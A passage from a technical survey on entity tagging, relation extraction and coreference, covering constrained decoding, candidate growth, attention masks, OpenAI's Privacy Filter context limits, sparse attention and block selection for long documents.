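Most of the benefit of a CRF may come from rules about which tag sequences are legal, which a programmer can write by hand. In *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers*, Lester, Pressel and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent taggers to label each word separately, then ran Viterbi with fixed penalties for illegal transitions. Training took about half as long as with a CRF. F1 on CoNLL-2003 was 91.4, compared with 91.6 for the CRF. The difference was not significant on this dataset or on two others.

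OntoNotes was the exception, with 86.1 against 87.4. Lester and colleagues looked at words that can have more than one tag, such as "Chicago" in "the Chicago River" and "the Chicago Bears". The previous tag leaves only one legal choice for about 71% of these words in CoNLL-2003 but only 16% in OntoNotes, so the fixed rules resolve far fewer of the difficult cases in OntoNotes. The method also worked less well with plain B/I/O tags than with the scheme the taggers used, which has an extra tag for the last word of a name.

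For BERT, Souza and colleagues used an even simpler rule and deleted I tags that had no valid predecessor. This raised the fine-tuned models' F1 by 1.2 points on average, more than the CRF added to any of them. *Optimizing small BERTs trained for German NER* (2021) describes a CRF that combines the two methods by penalizing forbidden transitions. Privacy Filter, a recent tagger for personal data, also uses Viterbi decoding.

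If illegal tags stay in the output, the extracted entities depend on which program reads them. *iobes* (2020) gives an example in which two programs extract different entities from the same tags. One of them, an official scoring script, starts a new entity whenever the type changes. If "Ada Okafor" were tagged B-PER, I-ORG, that script would extract a person called Ada and an organisation called Okafor.

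Long spans are especially likely to contain an error when a tagger treats each word separately. If each tag independently has a 99% chance of being right, all the tags in a 30-word span will be right only 74% of the time. *Improving reference mining in patents with BERT* (2021) reports on taggers that find references to scientific papers. BERT without a CRF sometimes broke a reference in the middle or missed its B tag. These errors were usually one or two words long. An older CRF without BERT made errors about four words long, nearly always at the edges of the reference, where the author and year often are. BERT was still better at finding references overall.

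Speed is another reason to prefer fixed rules when they work equally well. A CRF considers every pair of tags at every word, so 5 tags require 25 combinations per word, while the 113 entity categories in the Japanese clinical study would require over 51,000. On the security posts, the CRF increased processing time about sevenfold, from 0.7 to 5 milliseconds per post for most encoders. For tasks with many tags, *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes training on a random sample of the possible outputs. With BERT, this method reached a target accuracy in 5.1 seconds, about 15 times faster than an exact CRF.

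### Candidates grow faster than correct answers

A tagger makes one decision per word, so doubling the text doubles the number of decisions. The number grows faster for layers that score spans or pairs. A text of n tokens has n(n+1)/2 spans, which is about 33.6 million for ModernBERT's full window of 8,192 tokens. Limiting spans to ten tokens reduces this to about 82,000, but the layer then misses every longer entity.

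A document with m entities has m(m−1) ordered pairs. The number of true relations probably grows more slowly, because most people and companies in a long report have nothing to do with each other. Suppose an extractor finds 80% of the true relations and wrongly returns a relation for 1% of the unrelated pairs:

| | 20 entities | 80 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs | 380 | 6,320 |
| True relations | 10 | 40 |
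| True relations found | 8 | 32 |
| False relations returned | 3.7 | 62.8 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

Two thirds of the extractor's answers are now wrong, even though it classifies each pair as accurately as before. Its precision would stay at 0.68 only if its false-positive rate fell from 1% to about 0.24%.

Irrelevant text can also lower precision by adding entity pairs. If a page adds a list of ten unrelated people to the document with 20 entities, the number of pairs rises from 380 to 870. With the same error rates, precision falls from 0.68 to 0.48, even if the list doesn't change the model's judgement of any original pair.

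According to *Revisiting DocRED* (2022), the average DocRED document has 19.5 entities, 394 entity pairs and 12.5 labelled relations, and 97.1% of the pairs have no relation. Since each pair could have any of the dataset's 96 relation types, there are about 38,000 possible statements per document.

The 26-point drop in F1 in the larger hypothetical case is probably too pessimistic. At the rate measured for the BERT extractor on Re-DocRED, 60 more entities would lower F1 by around 14 points. Many of the additional pairs in a long document are names that never occur near each other, which an extractor can reject more easily.

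### Pruning

Pruning removes unlikely candidates before the computationally intensive comparison. A coreference system, for example, can drop spans that are unlikely to be mentions. This saves computation and removes some false candidates, but a true candidate dropped by mistake can't be recovered later. If pruning keeps 95% of the true entities, independently of each other, both members of a related pair survive about 90% of the time, which limits recall for relations to about 0.90.

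*Scaling Graph-Based Dependency Parsing with Arc Vectorization and Attention-Based Refinement* (2025) measures this trade-off in a parser. A dependency parser links each word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "Okafor joined Brightwell", both names depend on "joined". The parser keeps a few possible heads per word and compares them with a small transformer:

| Heads kept per word | Correct head among them | Parser's accuracy |
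|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96.9% |

Unlike most pruned systems, this parser can still output a head that the filter dropped, so its accuracy can exceed the share of correct heads that the filter keeps. Ten candidate heads were enough for single newspaper sentences, but a limit chosen on short texts may be too strict for long ones, where the filter has to choose from more candidates.

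### Thresholds and imbalance

A relation extractor returns a relation between two entities when the relation's score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false relations but also some true ones. Programmers often choose a single threshold using a development set, so it reflects the mix of related and unrelated entity pairs in that set. If the development documents are short, the threshold will probably be too low for long documents, which contain a larger share of unrelated pairs.

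A fixed threshold suits pairs only on average, as Guo, Kok and Bing (2023) argue in *Towards Integration of Discriminability and Robustness for Document-Level Relation Extraction*. Their extractor learns a threshold for each pair instead. It gives the pair a score fᵣ for every relation r and a score f₀ for "no relation", and compares them one relation at a time:

P(r) = exp(fᵣ) / (exp(fᵣ) + exp(f₀))

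A relation extractor can learn a threshold score f₀ for each entity pair and return every relation whose score fᵣ is higher. With fᵣ = 2 and f₀ = 1, the relation's probability, σ(fᵣ − f₀), is 0.73, and the extractor returns the relation. For another pair with the same fᵣ but f₀ = 3, the probability is 0.27, and it doesn't. ATLOP, a widely used relation extractor, also learns its threshold. But the same encoder produces both scores, so text that misleads the encoder can move the threshold along with the relation score.

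Training such a threshold is difficult when nearly all the examples are negative. The training error sums the mistakes on every relation, so the many absent relations can outweigh the few present ones. The easiest way to reduce the total is to raise the threshold f₀ for every example, which makes the extractor miss true relations. To counter this, Guo and colleagues add a term to the training error that penalises probabilities near 0.5. This term pushes present and absent relations away from the threshold in opposite directions.

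### Training on a sample of the negatives

Negative sampling trains on only a small random share of the negative examples, which reduces computation and imbalance. It also protects against missing labels, which are common when annotators face thousands of candidates. If a true relation has no label, ordinary training treats it as a negative and teaches the extractor to reject it, but a small random sample will probably leave it out. For each pair labelled as unrelated, Guo and colleagues sample a few of the absent relations as negatives.

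The same method works for entities. *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) hid some entity labels in the training data. On CoNLL-2003, a span model with negative sampling scored 1.9 points higher than a BERT tagger when each label had a 20% chance of being hidden, and 27.2 points higher at 60%. The two models also differ in their output layers, so sampling may not account for the whole gap.

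Negative sampling inflates the predicted probabilities, because the model trains on fewer negatives than real documents contain. If training keeps one negative in ten, the predicted odds of a relation are ten times too high. A pair with a true probability of 0.10 would then get about 0.53 and pass a threshold of 0.5. The programmer should therefore choose the threshold on complete documents with all their pairs, preferably documents similar in length to those the extractor will process.

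### How one link merges two clusters

In coreference resolution, the damage from one false link depends on which mentions it connects. Each mention links to at most one earlier mention, so only the first mention in a cluster has no such link. If the model wrongly links the first mention of one person to an earlier mention of another, their entire clusters merge.

Suppose a document mentions Ada Okafor 30 times and later introduces her brother Tom as "Mr Okafor". If the system links "Mr Okafor" to Ada and resolves Tom's other 19 mentions correctly, all 20 of his mentions join her cluster. That one link creates 30 × 20 = 600 false pairs. A program that fills in records would then list Tom's employer, age and address under Ada's name. A wrong link at Tom's tenth mention does less harm, since his first nine mentions stay separate.

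Long documents make such a merger both more likely and more harmful. Suppose each earlier mention has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly linked to a new person's first mention. The chance of a false link is then about 5% with 50 earlier mentions and 39% with 500. Clusters also grow as the document goes on, so later mergers create more false pairs. This may partly explain why coreference scores fall as documents grow.

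A better encoder reduces the problem. In the same 15 documents, Joshi and colleagues found that the smaller BERT confused related entities 12 times, for example by merging a park's "Ocean Theater" with its "Marine Life Center", and the larger BERT did so 7 times. Scores on the full test set are consistent with this small sample. The larger BERT had higher B³ precision, which falls sharply when clusters merge (76.5 versus 69.6), but almost the same recall (74.0 versus 73.8).

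Making the system link mentions less readily would prevent some mergers but split other people's mentions across several clusters. For a database, splits are often the safer error. A program can later combine two records with the same name and employer, but separating a merged record means going back to every mention.

### Parsing accuracy by distance

The clearest measurements of how distance affects different output layers come from parsers. A graph-based parser scores every possible link between two words and finds the tree with the highest total score. A transition-based parser builds the tree in small steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier steps, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

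Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, compared the two on 13 languages, with and without BERT's vectors as additional input to the same recurrent network. The table gives the percentage of correct links that each parser found with the right label, by the distance between the two words:

| Distance in words | Graph-based | Transition-based | Graph-based with BERT | Transition-based with BERT |
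|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| 3 | 77 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 67 | 64 | 72 | 71 |
| 8 | 61 | 58 | 67 | 67 |
| 10 or more | 66 | 63 | 71 | 71 |

Without BERT, the transition-based parser fell behind on longer links. BERT's vectors closed the gap, and both parsers reached an average accuracy of 84.9. Kulmizev and colleagues think the vectors supply information about the whole sentence at every step, so the parser makes fewer early mistakes. As with CRFs, the choice of output layer mattered less once the encoder was good.

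Both parsers still missed 29% of the longest links. Distance is probably not the only cause, since many long links join clauses or coordinated phrases, which are hard to parse anyway. Long sentences were less of a problem. With BERT, the graph-based parser scored 83.4 on sentences of up to 10 words, 86.2 on those of 21 to 30 words and 81.6 on those above 50. The groups contain different mixes of languages, which distorts the comparison somewhat.

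Errors can spread more when there is little training data. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) compares a graph-based parser with one that builds the tree from the top down, both without a pretrained encoder. The top-down parser scored lower on 10 of 12 languages. On Xhosa, which had the least training data, it scored 58.2 against the graph-based parser's 70.4. The paper attributes the lower scores to mistakes near the top of the tree, which affect everything below them, but notes that the top-down parser also has many more parameters, which could cause the same result on small datasets.

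Scoring each link separately avoids chains of errors, but the predicted links can contradict each other. In semantic dependency parsing, a word may have several heads, so the output doesn't have to form a tree. *Auxiliary Tasks to Boost Biaffine Semantic Dependency Parsing* (2024) reports punctuation marks with two heads where only one is possible. The parser predicted the right number of heads for about 95% of words in English and under 92% in French.

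With newer encoders, scoring links jointly brings no clear benefit in ordinary parsing. In the 2025 parsing study that measured pruning, a parser that scores each link separately averaged 93.6 on 12 languages, and a CRF that also scores pairs of neighbouring links averaged 93.4. For the separate-link parser and its variants, error rates stayed below 20% on links under 20 words long and rose steeply beyond about 30 words in French and 40 in English. Most of the errors were still on links of one to five words, because those are by far the most common.

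## Limiting which tokens can attend to each other

An output layer can only work with the vectors it receives. Several encoders therefore deal with distant and irrelevant text earlier, by restricting which tokens exchange information. They use an attention mask, a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. The encoder adds this entry to the attention score:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d + Mᵢₗ)

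The entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 if token i may attend to token j and −∞ if it may not. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a forbidden token has a numerator of 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Programs instead add a large negative number such as −10,000, which has the same effect.

A mask can reduce dilution, but it can also exclude a token that the model needs. In the earlier example, "She" scores 3 with "Ada" and 0 with each of the other eleven tokens, so "Ada" gets a weight of 0.65. If a mask leaves only "Ada" and four others, the same scores give "Ada" a weight of 0.83. If the mask excludes "Ada", "Ada" gets a weight of 0, whatever its score.

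### Local windows

The simplest mask lets each token attend only to its neighbours. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan) uses a window of 512 tokens, 256 on each side of the token. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. At Longformer's limit of 4,096 tokens, the window requires an eighth as many comparisons as full attention.

Information can still travel further by passing from layer to layer, as in Pande and colleagues' restricted versions of BERT. Here it can travel up to 3,072 tokens in each direction over 12 layers.

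Pretrained encoders adapt easily to a local attention window. Beltagy and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's full attention with a local window and filled the 4,096 positions with eight copies of its 512 position vectors. Before further training, the model's error in predicting masked words was 1.96 bits per character, close to RoBERTa's 1.85, and further pretraining on long documents reduced it to 1.71. With random vectors for the new positions, the error before further training was 10.3.

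A window also limits dilution, but Veličković and colleagues point out that even a local head can attend over more tokens than it did in training. This could affect taggers fine-tuned on single short sentences, whose heads have had little training in distributing attention over a full window.

### Global tokens and global layers

Local attention moves information slowly across a long document, so Longformer gives a few tokens global attention, which means that they attend to every token and every token attends to them. The programmer chooses these tokens to suit the task. When the encoder has to extract an answer, for example, they are the question's tokens.

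On WikiHop, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a model with only local attention had an accuracy of 65.5%. Adding global attention that used the same matrices as local attention raised accuracy to 72.2%, and giving global attention its own query, key and value matrices raised it to 73.8%.

*ETC* (Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues, 2020) adds separate global tokens, normally one per sentence. In the smaller version of the encoder, each text token attends to 84 neighbours on each side and to all the global tokens. Information can therefore move between any two sentences in two layers, into a global token in the first and out of it in the second. In some versions, a sentence's global token can attend only to the text of that sentence, so it acts as a summary of it.

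Longer inputs helped ETC answer questions about whole Wikipedia articles. Raising the input limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased F1 from 0.645 to 0.692 for finding the right paragraph and from 0.478 to 0.497 for the exact answer. In a separate comparison, doubling the amount of pretraining helped more than doubling the input length to 8,192 tokens.

The gains were tiny on two tasks closer to entity tagging. On OpenKP, where the encoder marks the key phrases of a web page, ETC scored 0.399 with 512 tokens and 0.400 with 4,096. On OntoNotes coreference, Longformer scored 78.6 and RoBERTa, run on separate segments, scored 78.4. Beltagy and colleagues explain that OntoNotes mentions are usually close together, so the output layer can link them across segments even when the encoder processes each segment separately.

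ModernBERT uses full attention in every third layer and a window of 128 tokens in the others, with no special global tokens. In the smaller version, eight of the 22 layers use full attention, so an input of 8,192 tokens needs a little over a third of the comparisons it would need if every layer did. Warner and colleagues report that ModernBERT processes inputs of this length almost twice as fast as earlier encoders.

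The two kinds of layer also use different position encodings. Warner and colleagues pretrained the network first on 1,024-token sequences, then on 8,192-token sequences for the last 300 billion tokens. For the second stage, they slowed the rotation of queries and keys in the global layers to suit the greater distances between tokens.

### Whether longer attention helps with distant mentions

Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2023), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, tested whether such encoders actually use distant text. They ran each encoder both on whole documents and on separate segments, which blocks attention between segments. For coreference on OntoNotes, they used one output layer that compares span vectors and another that works directly on token vectors. BigBird is an encoder like Longformer with some additional links between random parts of the text. The scores are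 the mean of the three coreference measures:

| Encoder | Output layer | 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | spans | 75.7 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| BigBird | spans | 76.0 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Longformer | tokens | 74.8 | 76.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| BigBird | tokens | 73.7 | 75.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.7 |

Scores rose up to 512 tokens and then levelled off. This plateau alone is weak evidence against long-range attention, because the average document has 467 tokens and many fit into a single 512-token segment.

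Qin and colleagues calculated B³ separately for mentions at different distances and found that it was highest for mentions 16 to 31 tokens apart. For distant mentions, Longformer did no better with long segments than with short ones, and its score fell more steeply with distance. They conclude that Longformer's attention fails to capture distant information.

This is consistent with Toshniwal's result on the much longer LitBank documents, where extending Longformer's segments from 512 to 4,096 tokens added only 0.4 points. The limit may be specific to these encoders, though, because Straka's later coreference systems, which use other encoders, benefited from inputs longer than 512 tokens.

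Qin and colleagues' results also help explain why BERT got worse with 512-token segments in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. With the span-based output layer, SpanBERT's score rose from 75.0 at 128 tokens to 76.6 at 512, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.6 to 76.8. Both models had been pretrained on sequences of up to 512 tokens. BERT's pretraining on short sequences is therefore a more likely cause of its drop than segment length itself, although Qin and colleagues did not repeat the test with BERT.

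They also examined XLNet, which processes a document in segments and reuses the vectors from earlier segments when processing later ones. The task was to decide whether a document of about 1,000 tokens supports a statement. With 128-token segments, the last segment, where XLNet makes its decision, accounted for 53.4% of the prediction under gradient-based attribution, and the first accounted for less than 0.01%.

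Global attention helped much more when the input included a question. On TriviaQA, where the encoder extracts answers from long documents, Longformer scored 63.9 with 512-token segments and 63.7 with the whole document. Giving the question's tokens global attention raised the whole-document score to 73.0. The advantage was larger on longer documents, probably because most of their text was far from the question.

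Entity tagging has no question whose tokens could be given global attention. When Qin and colleagues gave every token global attention in a coreference task, the scores fell slightly. For predictions about individual tokens, they recommend splitting the text into segments and using an ordinary encoder, an approach they found still competitive.

### Masks based on syntax

Grammatically related words can be far apart, so a fixed window may leave out useful words and keep useless ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built the mask from a dependency tree in *Improving BERT with Syntax-aware Local Attention*. "Okafor" and "Brightwell" both depend on "joined", so they are two links apart in the tree.

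A word may attend to another if the tree distance is at most a chosen limit m. Since parsers make mistakes, Li and colleagues also allow a word to use the position of its immediate neighbours in the tree:

D(i, j) = min dis(k, j), for k = i − 1, i, i + 1

Here dis(k, j) is the number of links between words k and j. The mask permits attention where D(i, j) ≤ m. BERT's full attention remains in place, and a learned gate gᵢ between 0 and 1 mixes the two sets of weights:

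final weights = gᵢ · local weights + (1 − gᵢ) · full weights

They tested the method on CoNLL-2003 and on FCE, a set of learners' essays in which the encoder has to mark the incorrect words. For comparison, they used the same gate with a plain window of three to five words on each side. Scores are F1 on CoNLL-2003 and, on FCE, F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall.

| Task | Encoder | BERT alone | With plain window | With syntax mask |
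|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (CoNLL-2003) | BERT-base | 91.6 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Names (CoNLL-2003) | BERT-large | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Wrong words (FCE) | BERT-base | 54.9 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| Wrong words (FCE) | BERT-large | 57.3 | 57.4 | 58.0 |

The syntax mask improved on BERT by 0.5 to 0.8 points. With the smaller BERT, a plain window, which needs no parser, achieved most of the gain on names. With the larger BERT, only the syntax mask made a noticeable difference.

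Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of parsing errors, but the formulas show how they would do harm. Suppose the limit m is 2. In the correct parse, "in March" depends on "joined", which is next to "Okafor", so D is 2 and "Okafor" may attend to "March". If the parser wrongly attaches "in March" to "Brightwell", D rises to 3 and the mask removes "March" from the local attention. The full attention still includes it, so with a gate of 0.8, "March" keeps a fifth of its ordinary weight.

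Learners' sentences are often ungrammatical, so the gains on FCE suggest that parsing errors don't cancel out the mask's benefit. But even with BERT's vectors, the parsers in the previous section missed 29% of links of ten words or more, so the mask is likely to be least reliable for distant words, which a plain window also misses.

A dependency tree also covers only one sentence, so a model can't use it to select evidence elsewhere in a document. For tasks with two sentences, Li and colleagues let every word attend to all of the other sentence. Scores rose on two tasks and fell on two.

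### Privacy Filter and its fixed reach

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, an open model that tags personal data such as names, phone numbers and passwords. It began as a generative model that processed text from left to right. OpenAI replaced its output layer with one that scores tags, changed the mask to allow attention in both directions, and trained the network on labelled text.

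In Privacy Filter, a token attends only to itself and to the 128 tokens on either side. Documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, shows that this limit applies in all eight layers, so the model has no global layers like ModernBERT's.

The mask fixes how far information can travel. Each layer extends the reach by another 128 tokens, so after eight layers it is

8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in each direction

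A cue 1,025 tokens away has no effect on a token's tag scores. Viterbi decoding then compares neighbouring tags, so one tag can still affect the next, but this step can't convey what a distant sentence means.

The table shows how many layers a cue 2,000 tokens away would need to reach a token under each mask:

| Mask | Layers needed | Layers available |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1 | all |
| ModernBERT-base | 1 global layer | 8 global layers |
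| ETC, through a global token | 2 | 12 |
| Longformer, local attention only | 8 | 12 |
| Privacy Filter | 16 | 8 |

Privacy Filter can accept up to 128,000 tokens in one pass, according to OpenAI's announcement. However, each token's scores depend on at most 2,049 tokens, or 1.6% of a full input. The model uses rotary encoding, so only the distances between tokens matter. A program could therefore split the document into pieces with an extra 1,024 tokens on each side and get the same scores, apart from rounding.

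The limit also has an advantage, since irrelevant text more than 1,024 tokens away can't distort the scores. Nearby text is evidently enough in many cases, since Privacy Filter reached a per-token F1 of 0.96 on a large benchmark of synthetic personal data.

### Clues before and after the data

To test how much the tags depend on context, OpenAI had language models write about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions. The clue came directly before the personal data ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), directly after it, or not at all. The table gives recall:

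| Category | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Names | 0.885 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| Phone numbers | 0.318 | 0.919 | 0.574 |
| Dates | 0.220 | 0.894 | 0.496 |
| Passwords and keys | 0.361 | 0.708 | 0.416 |
| Street addresses | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.368 |
| All eight categories | 0.584 | 0.863 | 0.705 |

A string of digits is harder to identify by its form alone than an email address. Overall precision followed the same order, at 0.816 without a clue, 0.869 with the clue after and 0.951 with the clue before.

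The mask lets tokens attend in both directions, so it can't explain why a clue works better before the data than after it. Pretraining is a more likely cause. The network learned to use earlier text during pretraining, and could learn to use later text only when it was trained to tag. The labelled examples may also contain more clues before the data than after it. OpenAI doesn't say which explanation applies.

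Another table in the model card gives a recall of 0.956 for what appear to be the same examples with the clue before the data. That table may use a different method of counting matches, so the differences between the conditions are more reliable than the individual figures.

### Definitions far from the data

Another of OpenAI's tests places the clue to what a number means far from the number itself. Early in the text, a speaker says that "marigold" will refer to an electricity account number. After a long, unrelated conversation, the speaker says that "marigold" is 7281-0543-98217. Recall fell as the distance between the definition and the number grew.

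OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. This shortage could explain errors within 1,024 tokens. Beyond that distance, more training data can't help, because the definition doesn't affect the scores.

The mask probably makes shorter distances difficult too. A definition 100 tokens back can reach the number in one layer, but one 500 tokens back needs at least four layers and one 900 tokens back needs all eight. When the two occurrences of "marigold" are more than 128 tokens apart, they can't attend to each other directly, so the unrelated tokens in between have to carry the definition forward before anything indicates that it will be needed. In ModernBERT, a global layer could match the two words directly.

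Further training could distinguish the two explanations. If scarce data is the only problem, fine-tuning on many such definitions should improve recall at every distance. If the mask is limiting recall, fine-tuning should help only at distances up to 1,024 tokens. Beyond that, recall should stay at the level for account numbers without a definition, which may still be above zero because many account numbers are recognisable by their form.

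To check the limit without training the model, a programmer can replace a definition more than 1,024 tokens from the number with unrelated text of the same length. The number's scores should not change.

### Unusual formatting

Other errors have nothing to do with distance. OpenAI tested personal data in formats that might be hard to recognise:

| Change to the data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
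| Line breaks inside it | 0.453 | 0.812 |
| Extra or unusual spaces | 0.699 | 0.631 |
| Digits written as words | 0.715 | 0.674 |
| Characters replaced with similar-looking symbols | 0.824 | 0.907 |
| "[dot]" or "at" in web and email addresses | 0.561 | 0.976 |
| Letters spelled out as "charlie", "oscar" and so on | 0.273 | 0.694 |

Line breaks mostly caused Privacy Filter to tag fragments by mistake. When a web address ran over several lines, the filter tagged "marissa" and "carter-1987" as people instead of tagging the whole address. Its precision was low on the spelling alphabet partly because many of the alphabet's words are also first names.

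There are no scores for the same examples in their normal format, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each change lowered the score. The model card also lists long documents and untidy layout among the conditions in which Privacy Filter breaks up spans or shifts their boundaries.

Misleading context also caused errors. One example described a gift card number as a dice-roll sequence. Across 178 examples of this kind, precision was 0.728 and recall 0.687. The misleading words were close to the data, so a narrower window would not have removed them.

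### Changing the temperature of softmax

Masks with fixed patterns decide in advance which tokens can compete for attention. Another approach lets them all compete but makes the competition sharper. Softmax can divide every score by a number θ, called the temperature:

αₖ = exp(eₖ / θ) / Σₗ exp(eₗ / θ)

Ordinary attention has a temperature of θ = 1. Suppose the relevant token among 8,192 scores 5 points above the rest, which gives it a weight of 0.02. With θ = 0.5, its lead doubles to 10 and its weight rises to 0.73. But if the wrong token has the highest score, a lower temperature gives that token more weight.

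Veličković and colleagues therefore adjust the temperature to how widely each head spreads its attention, measured by the entropy of the weights, H = −Σ αₖ ln αₖ. The entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally. A fitted formula converts the entropy into a temperature. For example, when about seven tokens share the weight equally, the entropy is about 2 and the formula gives a temperature of about 0.5. The method never raises the temperature above 1.

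To fit the formula, they collected cases in which their small network had not given the largest item the highest score. For each case, they then found the temperature that gave the largest item the most weight. In finding the largest item in a set, the method raised accuracy from 70.1% to 72.5% for 512 items and from 15.7% to 17.5% for 8,192. These gains are statistically significant but recover little of the accuracy the network lost on larger sets.

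They also tested it in Gemma, a generative model, on thirty algorithms written out as text. Applying the formula to the trained model did not work well, because many numbers consist of several tokens and a head may need to attend to all of them. Also using the formula during fine-tuning improved results on nearly all the algorithms.

Names would pose the same problem in an encoder, since a head that detects "Okafor" may need to attend to all of the name's wordpieces. Veličković and colleagues did not test a pretrained encoder. They call the method ad hoc and note that their proof that attention weights must shrink as the input grows still applies to it.

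### Weights of exactly zero

Softmax gives every permitted token some weight, however small. A function called α-entmax can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero:

pᵢ = [(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

Here zᵢ is token i's attention score, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is set so that the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. Larger values of α set more weights to zero.

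With α = 2, the formula is pᵢ = [zᵢ − τ]₊. Suppose the evidence scores 2.0, another useful token scores 1.8 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score 0.5. The threshold τ is then 1.4, so the evidence gets a weight of 0.6, the other useful token gets 0.4 and the rest get zero. Softmax would give the evidence a weight of less than 0.005. Adding another 1,000 tokens with a score of 0.5 would halve the softmax weight but leave the α-entmax weights unchanged.

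Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that this holds for any α above 1. A new token doesn't change the existing weights if its score is low enough, but one with a high enough score can take some or all of the evidence's weight. If a misleading sentence adds a token with a score of 2.6 to the example, that token gets a weight of 0.8, while the evidence drops to 0.2 and the other useful token to exactly zero. The function therefore protects much better against neutral filler than against statements that resemble the evidence, which did most of the harm in the secret-code experiments.

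Combining α-entmax with a distance penalty creates a kind of local window. Beyond some distance, the penalty pushes every score below the threshold, so those tokens get zero weight. Unlike a fixed mask's cutoff, this one depends on the head and on how well the tokens match.

A fixed α can also discard too many tokens in a long text, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues rescale the scores according to the text's length and content. In a test of recalling which items belonged together, a network trained on 64-token sequences was still 95.3% accurate at 65,000 tokens. However, their networks process text from left to right, and most of the tasks are artificial.

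In *AdaSplash*, Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025) tested α-entmax in pretrained encoders. They continued pretraining RoBERTa-base and ModernBERT-base on 2 billion tokens, gradually raising α from 1 to 1.5 or 2 during the first half. The comparison models had the same extra pretraining with softmax. On four search collections, an α of 1.5 raised ModernBERT's average score from 43.4 to 47.2, with gains on all four. RoBERTa's average rose from 40.7 to 43.4, but almost all of that gain came from one collection.

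They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify long court cases, with these F1 scores:

| Attention | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 74.4 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| α-entmax (α = 1.5) | 75.5 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 78.6 |

The advantage of α-entmax disappeared at 4,096 tokens and became a small loss at 8,192. If α-entmax helped mainly by preventing dilution, its advantage should have grown with the length of the text. Dilution may matter little for this task, since the evidence in a court case is probably spread over many passages.

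Finding the threshold takes extra computation, which Gonçalves and colleagues reduced with a program that finds it in a few steps and skips blocks of text whose weights are all zero. For a small generative model, a training step took 1.03 seconds, compared with 0.98 for an optimised version of softmax. They tested encoders on search and classification but not on tagging, coreference or relation extraction, where a zero weight in the wrong place could remove the only name that shows who a pronoun refers to.

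## Finding the sentences that matter

The sentence that shows what a name refers to can be anywhere in a document. Zhang, Whitehead and colleagues (2020), in *Global Attention for Name Tagging*, describe a news report about Zywiec, a Polish brewer. One sentence about its profits contains the words "Zywiec, whose full name is". Their baseline tagger labelled Zywiec a person because "whose full name is" often appears next to people's names. Other sentences in the report call Zywiec a brewer and a firm.

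Repeated mentions of a name are usually reliable evidence of its type. In the news data that Zhang and colleagues used, about 35% of the name mentions in a document were repeats, and 98.8% of the mentions of a repeated name had the same type. Their baseline tagger still gave some repeated names different types within one document. These inconsistencies accounted for 14% of its errors in English, 18% in German and 19% in Dutch. Tagging each name consistently could fix many of them.

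Amalvy, Labatut and Dufour (2023), in *The Role of Global and Local Context in Named Entity Recognition*, found that retrieving the right sentences from the whole document helps a tagger more than nearby text alone. Finding those sentences is difficult. A program can select them before encoding, so the encoder never processes the rest, or it can encode the whole document and then give more weight to the relevant parts.

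### Selecting blocks with a second encoder

Ding, Zhou and colleagues, in *CogLTX*, select text with one BERT-type encoder, the judge, and produce the answer with another, the reasoner. The program cuts the document into blocks of at most 63 tokens, so seven or eight fit into a 512-token window. To answer a question, it then works as follows:

1. The judge processes the question with each block separately and gives every token a relevance score between 0 and 1. A block's score is the average over its tokens.
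2. The program fills a window with the highest-scoring blocks, and the judge scores them again, this time all together.
3. The program keeps the best blocks, adds them to the question and searches the document again.

Repeating the search helps with questions that need a chain of facts. For example, one question asks who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles. A block about the café lists *Old School* among the films shot there. Another block, more than 512 tokens away, says that *Old School* is a 2003 comedy directed by Todd Phillips. That block doesn't mention the café, so it is hard to find from the question alone. Once the first block is added to the query, the judge can use the film's title to find the second.

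The judge needs training examples of relevant and irrelevant blocks. For question answering, the block with the answer is relevant, and some datasets also mark the supporting sentences. For tasks without such labels, Ding and colleagues create them. After each round of training, they remove one block at a time from the reasoner's input and recalculate the error on the correct answer. A block counts as relevant if removing it raises the error by more than 0.2, and as irrelevant if the error rises by less than 0.05. In between, the block keeps its current label.

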